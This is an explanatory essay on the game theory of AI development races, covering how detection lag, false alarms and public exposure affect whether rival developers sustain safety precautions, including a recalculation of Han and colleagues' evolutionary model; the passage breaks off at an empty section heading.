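# Reciprocal safety in an AI race: when rivals must monitor each other, and what regulation and agreements can add

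## Safety races, reciprocity and what monitoring does

Companies and states competing to build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) can move faster by skipping precautions such as safety tests, security work or a delay before release. These precautions take money and time, so a developer that takes them may fall behind a rival that does not. Some of the people in charge say they would accept the delay if everyone else did. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), opens with an exchange from January 2026 in which the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic each favoured a pause that all their competitors would join.

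Suppose two developers would each slow down if the other did, but neither can see inside the other's laboratory. Whether their mutual restraint needs monitoring depends on what each would gain by cheating and how many chances the other has to respond. It also depends on what "monitoring" means, because the word covers several different activities.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

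In this example, two developers, A and B, each choose once between safe development (taking the precautions) and unsafe development (skipping them). The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first, and higher is better.

| | B works safely | B works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| A works safely | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A works unsafely | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B works safely, A earns 3 by doing the same and 4 by skipping precautions and reaching the market first. If B works unsafely, A earns 1 by working unsafely and nothing by working safely, because it has paid for precautions and lost the race. A therefore does better by skipping precautions whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both skip precautions and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by working safely. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which two prisoners each gain by informing on the other, but both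 serve more time than if they had both kept quiet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out a basic version in which only the ranking of the payoffs matters and each player needs to know only their own. If the choice came only once, a camera in B's laboratory would therefore not help, because even after watching B take every precaution, A would earn 4 instead of 3 by skipping its own.

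*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how competition between AI companies could produce payoffs like these. When first place is worth more than second, a company that cuts its spending on safety improves its expected rank and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. Once all have cut, each holds roughly the position it would have held anyway, but with a riskier product. First place may not be worth more, however, because latecomers can learn from the pioneer's research and from the market, and sometimes do better. Where being first is worth little, the pressure to cut safety spending is weak. Drug companies also gain from speed, but Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason these companies don't race to the bottom is that regulation, liability and the market make them bear more of the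 cost of a dangerous product.

The game changes if a developer that skips precautions alone earns 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a serious accident would hurt it along with everyone else. If B works safely, A now prefers to work safely too, earning 3 rather than 2. If B works unsafely, A still prefers to work unsafely too, earning 1 rather than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. The last name comes from Rousseau's story about hunters, which *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) uses to describe relations between states. Together the hunters can trap a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Every hunter likes stag best, but one may still run for fear that another has misunderstood the plan, cannot resist a rabbit, or doubts somebody else in the party. Voicing this suspicion makes the others more likely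 to run too.

Information does matter here, because the developers lack only confidence in each other. With the changed numbers, A should work safely if it thinks the chance that B will do so is above one half. That threshold falls as mutual safety becomes more valuable. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) treat a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) as a trust dilemma, and put mutual restraint at 10 and mutual racing at 1. If a state that races alone gets 2 and the one left behind gets 0, which is the reading that fits their description of the game, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will too is above one in nine. They argue that because the gap between these payoffs is so wide, verification (using evidence to check that a party keeps an agreed limit) could be far from perfect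 and still make cooperation possible.

That conclusion depends on the payoffs, which are disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view, which it attributes to advocates of racing, that states face a prisoner's dilemma. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that choose between pausing and racing, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how high each state considers the cost of losing control of the technology, relative to the value of a safe win. When that cost is low, racing is the only stable outcome. At a higher cost, a mutual pause is also stable, and the states are in an assurance game. At a still higher cost, each state pauses whatever the other does. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. Since governments act on the cost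 as they perceive it, two governments with the same facts could be in different games.

Fudenberg and Koh find a similar change within a single race. While the risk of disaster is low relative to the profit from further development, a firm continues whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. Two developers might therefore fail to stop at first because each is tempted to continue, and later because neither is confident that the other will stop.

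Both developers may also decide that the precautions aren't worth taking. In the race game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round gives each player a payoff of 2 when both work unsafely and only 1 when both work safely. This is called Deadlock, and Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, advises anyone who observes a conflict to check for it before asking why cooperation failed. This particular race becomes a dilemma because a risk of disaster builds up over many unsafe rounds. Once that risk passes about 13 percent, two players who always work safely do better than two who never do. Below that level, the developers have no shared interest in safety that monitoring could protect, although the public may well have an interest in it.

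### Repeated play and reciprocity

Developers usually train, test and release one system after another, so each can adjust to what its rival did last time. Reciprocity means working safely as long as the rival does, and working unsafely when it doesn't. The simplest version, which game theorists call tit-for-tat, starts safe and then copies the rival's previous choice. In an AI race, this is the conditionally safe strategy.

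If the race in the first table runs for ten rounds and B follows this strategy, A earns 30 by working safely throughout. If A skips precautions from the start, it earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 13. Skipping precautions is still tempting in every round, but A now loses more by it than it gains. This assumes that B notices at once. If B takes seven rounds to find out, A earns 28 before B responds and 3 afterwards, for a total of 31, which is 1 more than it would earn by working safely.

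Oye names other conditions besides observation. The parties must expect to keep dealing with each other, they must care about later rounds, and the payoffs must stay roughly the same between rounds. A surprise attack violates the last condition because it changes what the victim can do afterwards, and a sudden breakthrough in AI might violate it too. A rival has time to respond in a long race, where the earnings along the way outweigh the final prize, but in a short race, where the prize outweighs the earnings, the winner may finish before the rival can respond. Askell and colleagues make the related point that very rapid progress would bring AI development closer to a game played only once.

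Cooperation can also break down when both sides know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both sides expect it, which removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the start. Oye thinks this matters little between governments, since they seldom know when the last round will come. A more practical difficulty is that each side must be able to change course when its rival does. Oye observes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even when cancelling it would be a response to a rival's move.

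Repetition also helps in the assurance game, but in a different way. Jervis points out that breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones lets each side see whether the other has kept its part before risking much more. A state that can survive being cheated can also wait to see what the other does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign. By the same reasoning, a developer that could recover quickly from a rival's unsafe sprint would need to monitor its rival less than one that could lose everything in a single round.

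### Three jobs that monitoring does

Peer observation is a developer's ability to see what its rival did, so that it can respond. It does not change the payoffs of each round. Katzke and Futerman argue that under treaty verification, each state would still race if the other did, but neither has a reason to start, because the other would see it and follow. This observation need not meet a formal standard of proof. Katzke and Futerman expect, for instance, that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide. It is much harder to see from outside whether staff are running their safety tests.

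Public exposure means that customers, the public or a regulator learn of a developer's unsafe work and the developer suffers for it. This lowers the payoff from unsafe work even if the rival never responds. Suppose, in the first table, that unsafe work comes to light half the time and the developer then forfeits that round's earnings. The payoff of 4 for cheating on a safe rival falls to 2 on average, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. A one-in-four chance of exposure would be enough to cancel the advantage of cheating on a safe rival. But exposure does not by itself make either developer confident that the other will work safely. If A expects B to work unsafely, A still earns half a point on average by doing the same and nothing by working safely.

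It is uncertain how much a real AI company loses when its unsafe conduct is exposed. Askell and colleagues compare complex machine-learning systems to aviation software, which customers cannot judge for safety. Harm to people who aren't its customers may cost the company little unless the law makes it pay.

The remaining job of monitoring is to supply proof that can justify a sanction. A regulator or treaty partner has to accept the evidence and know which limit the developer broke, so a rival's suspicion is not enough. Oye's discussion of numbers suggests why sanctions are worth this effort: a penalty can target only the offender, even when there are many developers. Responding to cheating with unsafe conduct affects only the cheater when there are two developers, but with twenty it also affects innocent ones and may spread the conduct it is meant to deter.

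Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes of industry self-regulation. The nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor the programme and impose meaningful sanctions. The chemical industry's Responsible Care has no such agreement, and observers generally consider it less successful. Askell and colleagues suggest that the regulator's backing may explain the difference, but the two industries differ in so many other ways that the comparison cannot establish this.

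### Detection, delay, false alarms and cost

Any of these kinds of monitoring can be good in one respect and poor in another. The most obvious respect is the chance of detection. A developer that expects to go undetected has little reason to fear reprisals, and Oye notes that this weakens the link between present conduct and future reprisals.

Delay can do as much damage, as the seven-round example showed. Fudenberg and Koh call the time between a rival's change of conduct and its discovery the detection lag. When the lag is long enough, they find, two firms can keep racing forever even though both would rather stop. But shortening the lag doesn't always help, because a firm then loses less by waiting for confirmation that its rival has stopped. If the firms trust each other only moderately, this can prevent an early stop that would have been possible with a longer lag.

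False alarms especially damage reciprocity. Suppose both developers follow the conditionally safe strategy and A misreads one of B's safe rounds as unsafe. A works unsafely in the next round, and B copies that in the round after. By then A has seen B work safely and returned to working safely itself, so the two keep taking turns working unsafely, and each earns an average of 2 a round instead of 3. Vague rules can start the same cycle even when both developers observe each other accurately, because safety is a matter of degree and they may disagree about how much precaution counts as safe.

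Inspections are expensive, but a bigger problem may be what inspectors learn beyond whether a state is complying. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because it needs enough transparency to show compliance, but not so much that it threatens a state's security. Katzke and Futerman hope that superintelligence would escape this trade-off, because a project to build it would be separate from civilian AI and inspectors could check it without learning much else. They concede that no such separation exists for AI in general. Their hope is much weaker if the most advanced commercial models and the dangerous projects turn out to be the same systems.

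Some disagreements in the literature arise because papers use "monitoring" to mean different things. In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), it means the chance that unsafe work is publicly exposed and the developer loses that round's payoff. Separately, developers who follow the model's conditionally safe strategy see their rival's last move without error or delay. Fudenberg and Koh use "monitoring" for the speed at which a firm learns that its rival has stopped. Restraint could therefore survive weak monitoring in one model and collapse under it in the other without contradiction. Other disagreements are real and concern the payoffs.

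Several kinds of evidence bear on the question. Mathematical models show what follows from assumed payoffs and monitoring, but not which payoffs real developers face. Experiments test how people and language models behave in games with such payoffs, but for small stakes. Past agreements between rivals and the conduct of AI companies involve real stakes, but both have many causes. That conduct includes the calls in 2026 for pacing, a deliberate slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Technical studies examine what an inspector could verify.

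## Repeated-game theory: how much detection reciprocity needs

Economists have worked out how well rivals must observe each other for cooperation to last, mostly with cartels and business partnerships in mind. Let R be what each developer earns in a round when both work safely, P what each earns when both work unsafely, and T what a developer earns by working unsafely while its rival works safely. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is higher than R and R is higher than P. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer puts on the next round's earnings relative to this round's. A developer may discount the next round out of impatience, or because the race may be over by then. If the second reason is the only one, a d of 0.9 means that the race has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each round and lasts ten rounds on average.

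### Trigger strategies and two conditions

A developer that follows a trigger strategy switches from safe to unsafe work when a particular event occurs. Under grim trigger, the harshest version, it works safely until it first sees its rival cheat, and unsafely from then on. Few real developers would be so unforgiving, but grim trigger shows the most that retaliation can deter. A cheater can always secure P by continuing to work unsafely, so no response can push its payoff below P, and milder responses will fail wherever grim trigger does.

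Suppose B follows grim trigger but discovers cheating only after k rounds. If A works safely, it earns R in every round, and since earnings n rounds ahead count for d^n, this is worth R/(1 − d) in total. If A cheats, it earns T for k rounds and P from then on, which is worth

[T(1 − d^k) + P d^k] / (1 − d).

Safety holds when R/(1 − d) is at least as large as this. Rearranging gives the lag condition:

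d^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Now suppose that B notices each round of cheating with probability q, either at once or never. One round of cheating brings A an extra T − R today. With probability q it also costs A the difference between R and P in every later round, a loss worth d(R − P)/(1 − d). The expected loss outweighs or matches the gain under the detection condition:

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P)).

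With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the lag condition requires d^k to be at least one half. A lag of one round means that B responds in the next round. If d = 0.9, d^k is 0.53 for a lag of six rounds and 0.48 for seven, so mutual safety survives a lag of up to six rounds. The table gives the results for other values of d.

| d | Average length of the race, if d is just the chance that it continues | Longest lag | Lowest chance of detection per round |
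|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 rounds | 1 round | 100% |
| 0.8 | 5 rounds | 3 rounds | 25% |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 6 rounds | 11% |
| 0.99 | 100 rounds | 68 rounds | about 1% |

A long future can therefore make up for poor monitoring. In a race of a hundred rounds, B can miss almost every instance of cheating and still deter it, because A loses so much when it is caught once. But reciprocity can't deter cheating if the chance of detection is zero, because a developer that never sees what its rival does has nothing to respond to. With q = 0, no value of d below 1 meets the detection condition, though public exposure might still restrain the rival.

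The conditionally safe strategy punishes less than grim trigger, so it needs a longer future to deter cheating. Suppose a developer that works safely while its rival cheats earns 0. If A cheats once and then returns to safe work, B copies the cheating a round later, so A gains 2 now and loses 3 in the next round. Even when B sees everything, this deters A only if d is at least two-thirds, compared with one half for grim trigger.

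Delay has the same effect in much more general games. *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags* (Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers, 2011) studies players who, like the AI firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, may learn of a move late. Suppose news of a move, normally available by the next round, can arrive up to five rounds late. The players can then treat rounds 1, 7, 13 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 8, 14 and so on as another, and continue this way to make six games. Each game is free of lags because everyone has seen the result of one of its rounds before the next begins. But those rounds are six apart, so the players weight the next one by d^6 instead of d, which matches the d^k in the lag condition. The method requires players to know when each move was made, so a developer would have to learn both that its rival skipped a test and when.

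### False alarms

Both conditions assume that B never mistakes safe work for cheating. If B can make that mistake, rivals that have kept their word must sometimes punish each other. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, explain why with a model of a cartel. The firms agree to limit output to keep the price high, but each firm sees only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price falls when a firm overproduces and also when demand is weak. The firms therefore set a trigger price. Whenever the market price drops below it, they all spend a fixed number of periods producing as much as they would without a cartel, then return to the agreed limits.

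In the model's equilibrium no firm ever cheats, so every firm knows that a low price means only that demand was weak. They start a price war anyway, because if low prices had no consequences, each firm would gain by overproducing. A single firm would not gain by sitting out the price war, because once the others have raised their output, its own best reply is to do the same. Green and Porter argue that repeated price wars can be part of what makes collusion work, whereas economists had tended to read them as a series of failed attempts to collude. By the same logic, an occasional spell of unsafe work by two AI developers would not prove that reciprocity between them had broken down.

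The harm from such spells depends on how long they last. In the example with d = 0.9, suppose both developers see the same alarm, which goes off after 50 percent of the rounds in which one of them cheats and 5 percent of the rounds in which both work safely. If one alarm ends mutual safety for good, the first false alarm does so after 20 rounds on average. Each developer then averages about 2.4 a round, with later rounds counting for less, compared with 3 if there were no false alarms. If both instead work unsafely for four rounds and then return to safe work, cheating still leaves a developer worse off, and the average rises to about 2.7. Three rounds of punishment would be slightly too few to deter cheating. Even with the four-round punishment, the developers spend about one round in six punishing each other when neither has cheated.

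False alarms also raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating. With permanent punishment and no false alarms, an 11 percent chance of catching each round of cheating was enough. A 5 percent false-alarm rate raises the required chance to 21 percent. This is because an alarm deters cheating only to the extent that cheating makes the alarm more likely, and because a developer has less reason to protect mutual safety if a false alarm may soon end it anyway.

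Forgiveness also shortens the run of alternating unsafe moves that one misreading starts between two conditionally safe developers. If each ignores one in four apparent offences, the retaliation ends after three unsafe moves on average. With d = 0.9, a developer that cheats once still loses slightly more than it gains, but much more forgiveness would make cheating worthwhile. Laboratory experiments are needed to find out whether people forgive this much when monitoring is noisy.

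### How patience trades against evidence

Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, give a general measure of how much evidence cooperation needs. They define the detectability of cheating by how much it changes the probabilities of the signals that anyone might see. If an alarm is as likely after safe work as after unsafe work, detectability is zero. They prove that in any equilibrium

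gain from cheating ≤ √( d/(1 − d) × detectability × variance of the player's payoff ),

where each quantity is an average over the whole game. The variance comes in because punishment works only by making a player's earnings depend on the signals. If detectability is far below 1 − d, the rate at which players discount the future, the players do roughly what they would do in a single round. If it is far above that rate, cooperation is possible, at least when all players see the same signals and each signal concerns one player's conduct.

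One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player's signal is correct with a fixed probability. If the signals are right 55 percent of the time and d is 0.9, their inequality implies that both players can cooperate in fewer than half of the rounds, again giving later rounds less weight. If d is 0.99, the limit rises to about nine-tenths. Actual cooperation could be well below these upper limits.

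The limit applies no matter who receives the signals, even if a neutral mediator collects all the evidence and tells each player what to do. An inspectorate that only pooled what rivals already knew about each other therefore could not overcome the limit, but one that gathered new evidence could.

Shorter rounds may not help sustain cooperation when monitoring is noisy. Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) point out in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* that under perfect monitoring, players benefit equally from a lower interest rate, shorter rounds or faster reports. With noise, these changes are no longer equivalent. For some common kinds of noisy signal, Sugaya and Wolitzky show that halving the length of a round roughly halves both the evidence it yields and the discounting between rounds, so the ratio between them does not improve. This qualifies Jervis's advice to break a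 large bargain into small steps, because each smaller step also reveals less when observation is noisy.

### Public signals, private signals and the folk theorems

The firms in Green and Porter's cartel can coordinate because they all watch the same price, so they agree on when a price war has begun and when it is over. Rivals that rely on private signals can't coordinate this way. Suppose A and B each have their own informants, whose errors are independent, and each expects the other to be working safely. If B's informant reports that A has cheated, A doesn't know about the report and will behave as it would have without it. B's best choice is therefore the same as if the report had been favourable. If that choice was to keep working safely, B will ignore the report, and its monitoring won't deter A from cheating.

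In theory, the solution is to make B exactly indifferent between punishing and not punishing, so that it is willing to base its choice on the report. That indifference depends on the precise value of d, so *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examines how much cooperation is possible when the same strategies have to work for every sufficiently high d. A great deal is possible when players see each other's moves perfectly, but in the prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals, both players cheat in every round. This is a serious objection to any scheme that relies only on each side's secret intelligence about the other, because AI developers do not know how many rounds they have left.

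Folk theorems describe which outcomes repeated play can sustain. In the standard version, players observe each other's actions perfectly, and sufficiently patient players can sustain in equilibrium any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin, 1994) extends this result to players who see only a noisy public signal. Its central condition is that players can use the signal to distinguish one player's cheating from another's. A general rise in AI accidents would not meet this condition, but incident reports that named the developer might.

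Cavounidis and colleagues give an example in which a public signal doesn't show which player cheated. A good signal appears 90 percent of the time if both players cooperate and 80 percent of the time if either one cheats. A bad signal is evidence of cheating, but the players can respond only by making both of them worse off. Because bad signals sometimes appear even when both cooperate, some loss remains however patient the players are. If the signal pointed to one player, they could shift earnings from the likely cheater to the likely victim without reducing their combined earnings.

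Results for private signals came later. Sugaya (2012) proves in *The Nash-Threat Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that patient players can sustain outcomes better for all of them than the equilibrium of a single round, if they can exchange messages that don't affect their payoffs and their signals are informative enough. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proves a folk theorem without messages for almost all two-player games, provided each player can receive enough different signals. This is consistent with the bleak result of Cavounidis and colleagues, because they require the same strategies to work for a whole range of d, while a folk theorem lets the players adjust their strategies to a d that they know exactly. Rivals with only private information about each other can therefore cooperate in principle, but the proof gives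 little reason to expect that real developers would work out how.

### Why a race that ends is different

A folk theorem takes the monitoring as given and assumes that players are patient enough. Almost any informative signal is sufficient if the discount factor d is close enough to 1. But developers can't choose d. If a race has an even chance of ending after each round, d is at most 0.5, and a result proved for values near 1 may not hold there. The theorems also don't determine which outcome will occur, since unsafe work by both sides forever is an equilibrium at every level of patience.

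Cooperation may be possible even when players know which round is last, despite the argument that a known final round undoes it from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that people playing long games of fixed length behave much as they do in games without a set end, except in the last few rounds. A slight suspicion that the other player might not always cheat can make cooperation rational for most of the game.

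The greater difficulty is that payoffs change as the end of a race approaches. Green and Porter assume an industry that is stable over time, and the folk theorems discussed here repeat the same game in every round. In an AI race, a round of cheating may be worth much more when the final prize is within reach. Suppose this raises T from 5 to 10 and leaves R and P at 3 and 1. With d = 0.9, the longest tolerable lag falls from six rounds to two, and the necessary chance of detection rises from 11 to 39 percent. With d = 0.5, the necessary chance is 350 percent, so B could not deter cheating even by catching every act immediately.

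## Evolutionary models of a long race: reciprocity under weak monitoring

Repeated-game theory is used to work out whether a developer that thinks ahead would gain by cheating. Evolutionary game theory assumes less foresight. Developers compare their earnings with others' and tend to copy the practices of those earning more. In *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) applied this method to AI and concluded that reciprocity is an efficient solution by itself in a long race, "even when monitoring of unsafe development is hard", but fails in a short one. They revised the paper in January 2020 as *To regulate or not* and published it in a journal the same year. The long-race result is in both the preprint and the revision, but it depends on a narrow meaning of "monitoring" and on a payoff that leaves out a risk.

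### The race and its payoffs

Two developers race towards supremacy in a field of AI, which takes W development steps to reach. A developer that works safely completes one step per round and pays c for its precautions. One that works unsafely skips them and completes s steps per round, where s > 1, so it finishes in W/s rounds. In each round the two share a market worth b in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first wins a prize B, and they split it if they finish together.

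Unsafe work carries two risks. In each round of unsafe work, the developer is found out with probability p_fo and then earns nothing in that round. A disaster may also occur, in which case the developer loses everything it has earned. The probability of a disaster over the whole race is p_r for a developer that always works unsafely, and half that for one that works unsafely in half of the rounds.

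The next table gives what a developer earns in one round, before the risk of disaster.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | b/2 − c | (1 − p_fo) b/(s + 1) + p_fo b − c |
| Developer works unsafely | (1 − p_fo) s b/(s + 1) | (1 − p_fo²) b/2 |

A safe developer facing an unsafe rival usually gets the smaller share of the market, but it gets the whole market if the rival is caught. If both are unsafe, a developer gets half the market when neither is caught, all of it when only the rival is caught, and nothing when it is caught itself. The last entry in the table is the average over these cases.

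Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5. With no chance of exposure, two safe developers then earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn 2 each. If only one works unsafely, it earns 2.4 and the other earns 0.6. These are also the round payoffs of the Deadlock in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The Deadlock arises because the market is worth 4 whatever the developers do, and working faster only changes how they divide it. If both skip precautions, they still split the market equally and save the cost of the precautions. In a long race, only the risk of a disaster or of exposure can make safety worthwhile for the pair.

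### How a strategy spreads

The model has three strategies: always safe, always unsafe and the conditionally safe strategy, which is tit-for-tat.

Han and colleagues place these strategies in a population of 100 virtual developers, who race against each other in pairs. From time to time one developer compares its average earnings per round with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

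1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in earnings)).

The number β sets how strongly earnings guide imitation. At β = 0.1, the main value in the revision, a developer has only a 52.5 percent chance of copying another who earns 1 more per round. Small advantages still add up, because a strategy takes over the population only after many such comparisons.

Very rarely, a developer tries a strategy at random. The newcomer's strategy then either dies out or takes over before anyone tries another. With no advantage at all, it takes over a population of 100 one time in a hundred. Strategy X is risk-dominant over strategy Y if a single X developer is more likely to take over a population of Y than the other way round. In a large population, this is so when

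(X's payoff against X) + (X's payoff against Y) > (Y's payoff against X) + (Y's payoff against Y).

Strategy X is risk-dominant over Y if it earns more than Y when half the population follows each. Even then, Y may occasionally take over, and a population using Y may resist a single player using X most of the time.

Only a few companies lead in AI, and they employ strategists, so the percentages from such simulations are poor forecasts. Comparing payoffs is more useful because it shows which strategy would tend to spread and why.

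### The long-race result

In a very long race, the prize and anything that happens only in the first round add almost nothing to average earnings per round. With the example's numbers and no exposure, the strategies then earn the following averages in Han and colleagues' matrix.

| | Against always safe | Against conditionally safe | Against always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
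| Conditionally safe | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Always unsafe | 2.4 (1 − p_r) | 2 (1 − p_r) | 2 (1 − p_r) |

Suppose the disaster risk is 0.4. When always safe is compared with always unsafe, the safe strategy's payoffs total 1.6 (1 + 0.6) and the unsafe strategy's total 2.64 (1.44 + 1.2), so unsafe work spreads. When conditionally safe is compared with always unsafe, the totals are 3 (1 + 2) and 2.4 (1.2 + 1.2), so safety spreads. The results differ because an unsafe developer takes advantage of a conditionally safe one only in the first round, but of an always safe one for the whole race.

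The same sums give the lowest disaster risk at which each strategy is risk-dominant over always unsafe. Always safe needs a risk above 0.64, and the conditionally safe strategy needs only 0.25. For any chance of exposure, Han and colleagues' condition for the conditionally safe strategy is

p_r > 1/2 − (b − 2c) / (2b(1 − p_fo²)).

Both thresholds fall as exposure becomes more likely, but the threshold for always safe falls faster. With the example's numbers, the two cross when the chance of exposure is a little over 0.38, where each strategy needs a disaster risk of about 0.21 to beat always unsafe. Above that chance of exposure, it is better to stay safe against an unsafe rival than to retaliate, because a safe developer takes the whole market whenever the rival is found out, while a developer that retaliates may be found out too. Once the chance of exposure passes about 0.49, always safe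 beats always unsafe even with no risk of disaster. The conditionally safe strategy needs a chance of about 0.71 to do the same.

The simulations show the same reversal, but the differences are smaller than the thresholds might suggest. In the preprint, Han and colleagues simulate a race of a million steps with a disaster risk of 0.75 and very weak imitation (β = 0.01). When the chance of exposure is 0.1, the population spends 43 percent of the time conditionally safe, 37 percent always safe and 20 percent always unsafe. Raising the chance of exposure to 0.9 makes always safe the most common strategy and reduces the always unsafe share to 13 percent.

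Reciprocity leads by so little partly because conditionally safe and always safe developers behave identically, and so earn the same, when nobody works unsafely. A population can therefore drift from one strategy to the other by chance. Once most developers would no longer retaliate, an unsafe newcomer can succeed more easily.

In these simulations, a race must be very long before the prize has little effect. The prize is 10,000, as much as the whole market yields in 2,500 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds it adds 1 per round, and the matrix then gives the conditionally safe strategy a threshold of 0.44 instead of 0.25. At 100,000 rounds the threshold is 0.28. A company that released four systems a year would need 2,500 years to complete 10,000 rounds. The result is therefore better read as one about small prizes. It applies to AI developers if being first to the final goal is worth little compared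 with ordinary sales of each system, but not if the winner takes over the market permanently.

### Who does the monitoring

In the preprint, Han and colleagues introduce the chance of being found out, p_fo, as the effect of "institutional or peer monitoring". In the payoffs, however, it represents only public exposure. Even when p_fo is zero and customers and regulators learn nothing about unsafe work, the rival still learns everything about it one round later, without error.

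The long-race result therefore shows only that reciprocity can make up for weak public exposure when rivals can still see each other.

A small change to the model shows how much this matters. Suppose a conditionally safe developer hears of unsafe work only when it becomes public, and otherwise assumes that its rival was safe. With no chance of exposure, it never retaliates, so it behaves exactly like an always safe developer and has the same threshold, 0.64. With a one-in-ten chance of exposure, it retaliates in one round out of ten against a rival that is always unsafe. Han and colleagues don't consider this case, but their payoffs give a threshold of about 0.53. That is slightly below the 0.56 threshold for an always safe developer at the same chance of exposure, and more than twice the published 0.25.

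A longer memory would solve most of the problem. If a developer permanently stopped working safely once it detected unsafe work by its rival, detecting an unsafe rival would take ten rounds on average. Ten rounds are negligible in a race of a million, so the developer's threshold would again be about 0.25. This agrees with the detection condition from repeated-game theory. The forgiving rule that Han and colleagues chose fails under weak peer observation because it responds only to the latest round.

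But the model leaves out false alarms, which make unforgiving rules do badly. If two conditionally safe developers mistake safe work for unsafe work as often as the reverse, one mistake starts the familiar cycle of retaliation, and the next may end it or make both of them unsafe. Given enough time, each works unsafely in half of the rounds, however rare the mistakes are. The long race that makes retaliation so effective in the model would also leave time for this to happen.

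Public exposure can deter more strongly even if detection doesn't improve. In the revision, Han and colleagues also consider a developer that loses its market share for several rounds after being found out. They report that in a long race this has the same effect as full monitoring. Suppose a developer has a one-in-ten chance of being found out in each round, and exposure means losing its market share for that round and the next 49. By their formula, against a safe rival it keeps only about 18 percent of what it would earn if nobody ever found out, compared with 90 percent if it loses only the round in which it is exposed. For a regulator that can rarely catch anyone, a long exclusion from the market might therefore be a good substitute for more inspectors, provided that the regulator could enforce it.

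### The disaster risk of retaliating

In the example with a disaster risk of 0.4, a conditionally safe developer that meets an always unsafe one averages 2 a round, while the always unsafe developer averages only 1.2, even though both work unsafely from the second round onwards. The matrix multiplies the always unsafe developer's earnings by 1 − p_r, to allow for disasters, but not the conditionally safe developer's. This conflicts with the model's rule that the risk rises with the share of rounds in which a developer works unsafely, because in a long race that share is nearly 100 percent for both.

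If the retaliating developer bears the same risk, it also averages 1.2. Its total in the comparison then falls from 3 to 2.2, below the 2.4 for the always-unsafe strategy, so unsafe work spreads. Its threshold without exposure rises from 0.25 to 0.5. The preprint and the revision use the same matrix, so the 0.25 threshold depends on omitting this risk in both.

The table compares the thresholds. The last column is a recalculation that charges the conditionally safe developer for its own unsafe rounds.

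| Chance of exposure per round | Always safe | Conditionally safe, as published | Conditionally safe, bearing its own disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Reciprocity still does better than unconditional safety when exposure is unlikely, but its advantage is much smaller. Without exposure, the range of disaster risks in which reciprocity succeeds and unconditional safety fails shrinks from 0.25–0.64 to 0.50–0.64. The two thresholds now cross at an exposure chance of about 0.18 instead of 0.38.

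The original matrix may be defensible, because Han and colleagues say in the preprint's discussion that they assume a disaster can occur only once somebody has completed all W steps. A developer that was safe in the first round and unsafe afterwards stays slightly behind its unsafe rival, so it might never reach the dangerous point. The later experiment paper, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, makes this an explicit rule, so only a player who wins or ties can suffer the setback. It reports that with a maximum risk of 90 percent, conditional safety is the only equilibrium among the strategies it considers, because staying half a step behind is safer than winning.

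This would make sense if the danger came only with the final breakthrough. It makes less sense for accidents with systems already on sale, since a company in second place that skips the same tests can have the same accidents. In the revision, Han and colleagues themselves describe a setback that may come during the race. In a long race, the systems sold along the way matter more than the final breakthrough.

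Their treatment of shared disasters produces the same number in a different way. Here an unsafe developer's disaster also destroys a fraction of the earnings of a safe or conditionally safe rival. Without exposure, the conditionally safe strategy's threshold is 0.33 if the rival loses half its earnings and 0.5 if it loses everything. Sharing the danger makes reciprocity less successful in this model, because a developer that responds to unsafe work can now lose its earnings through its rival's disaster.

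### A strategy missing from the model

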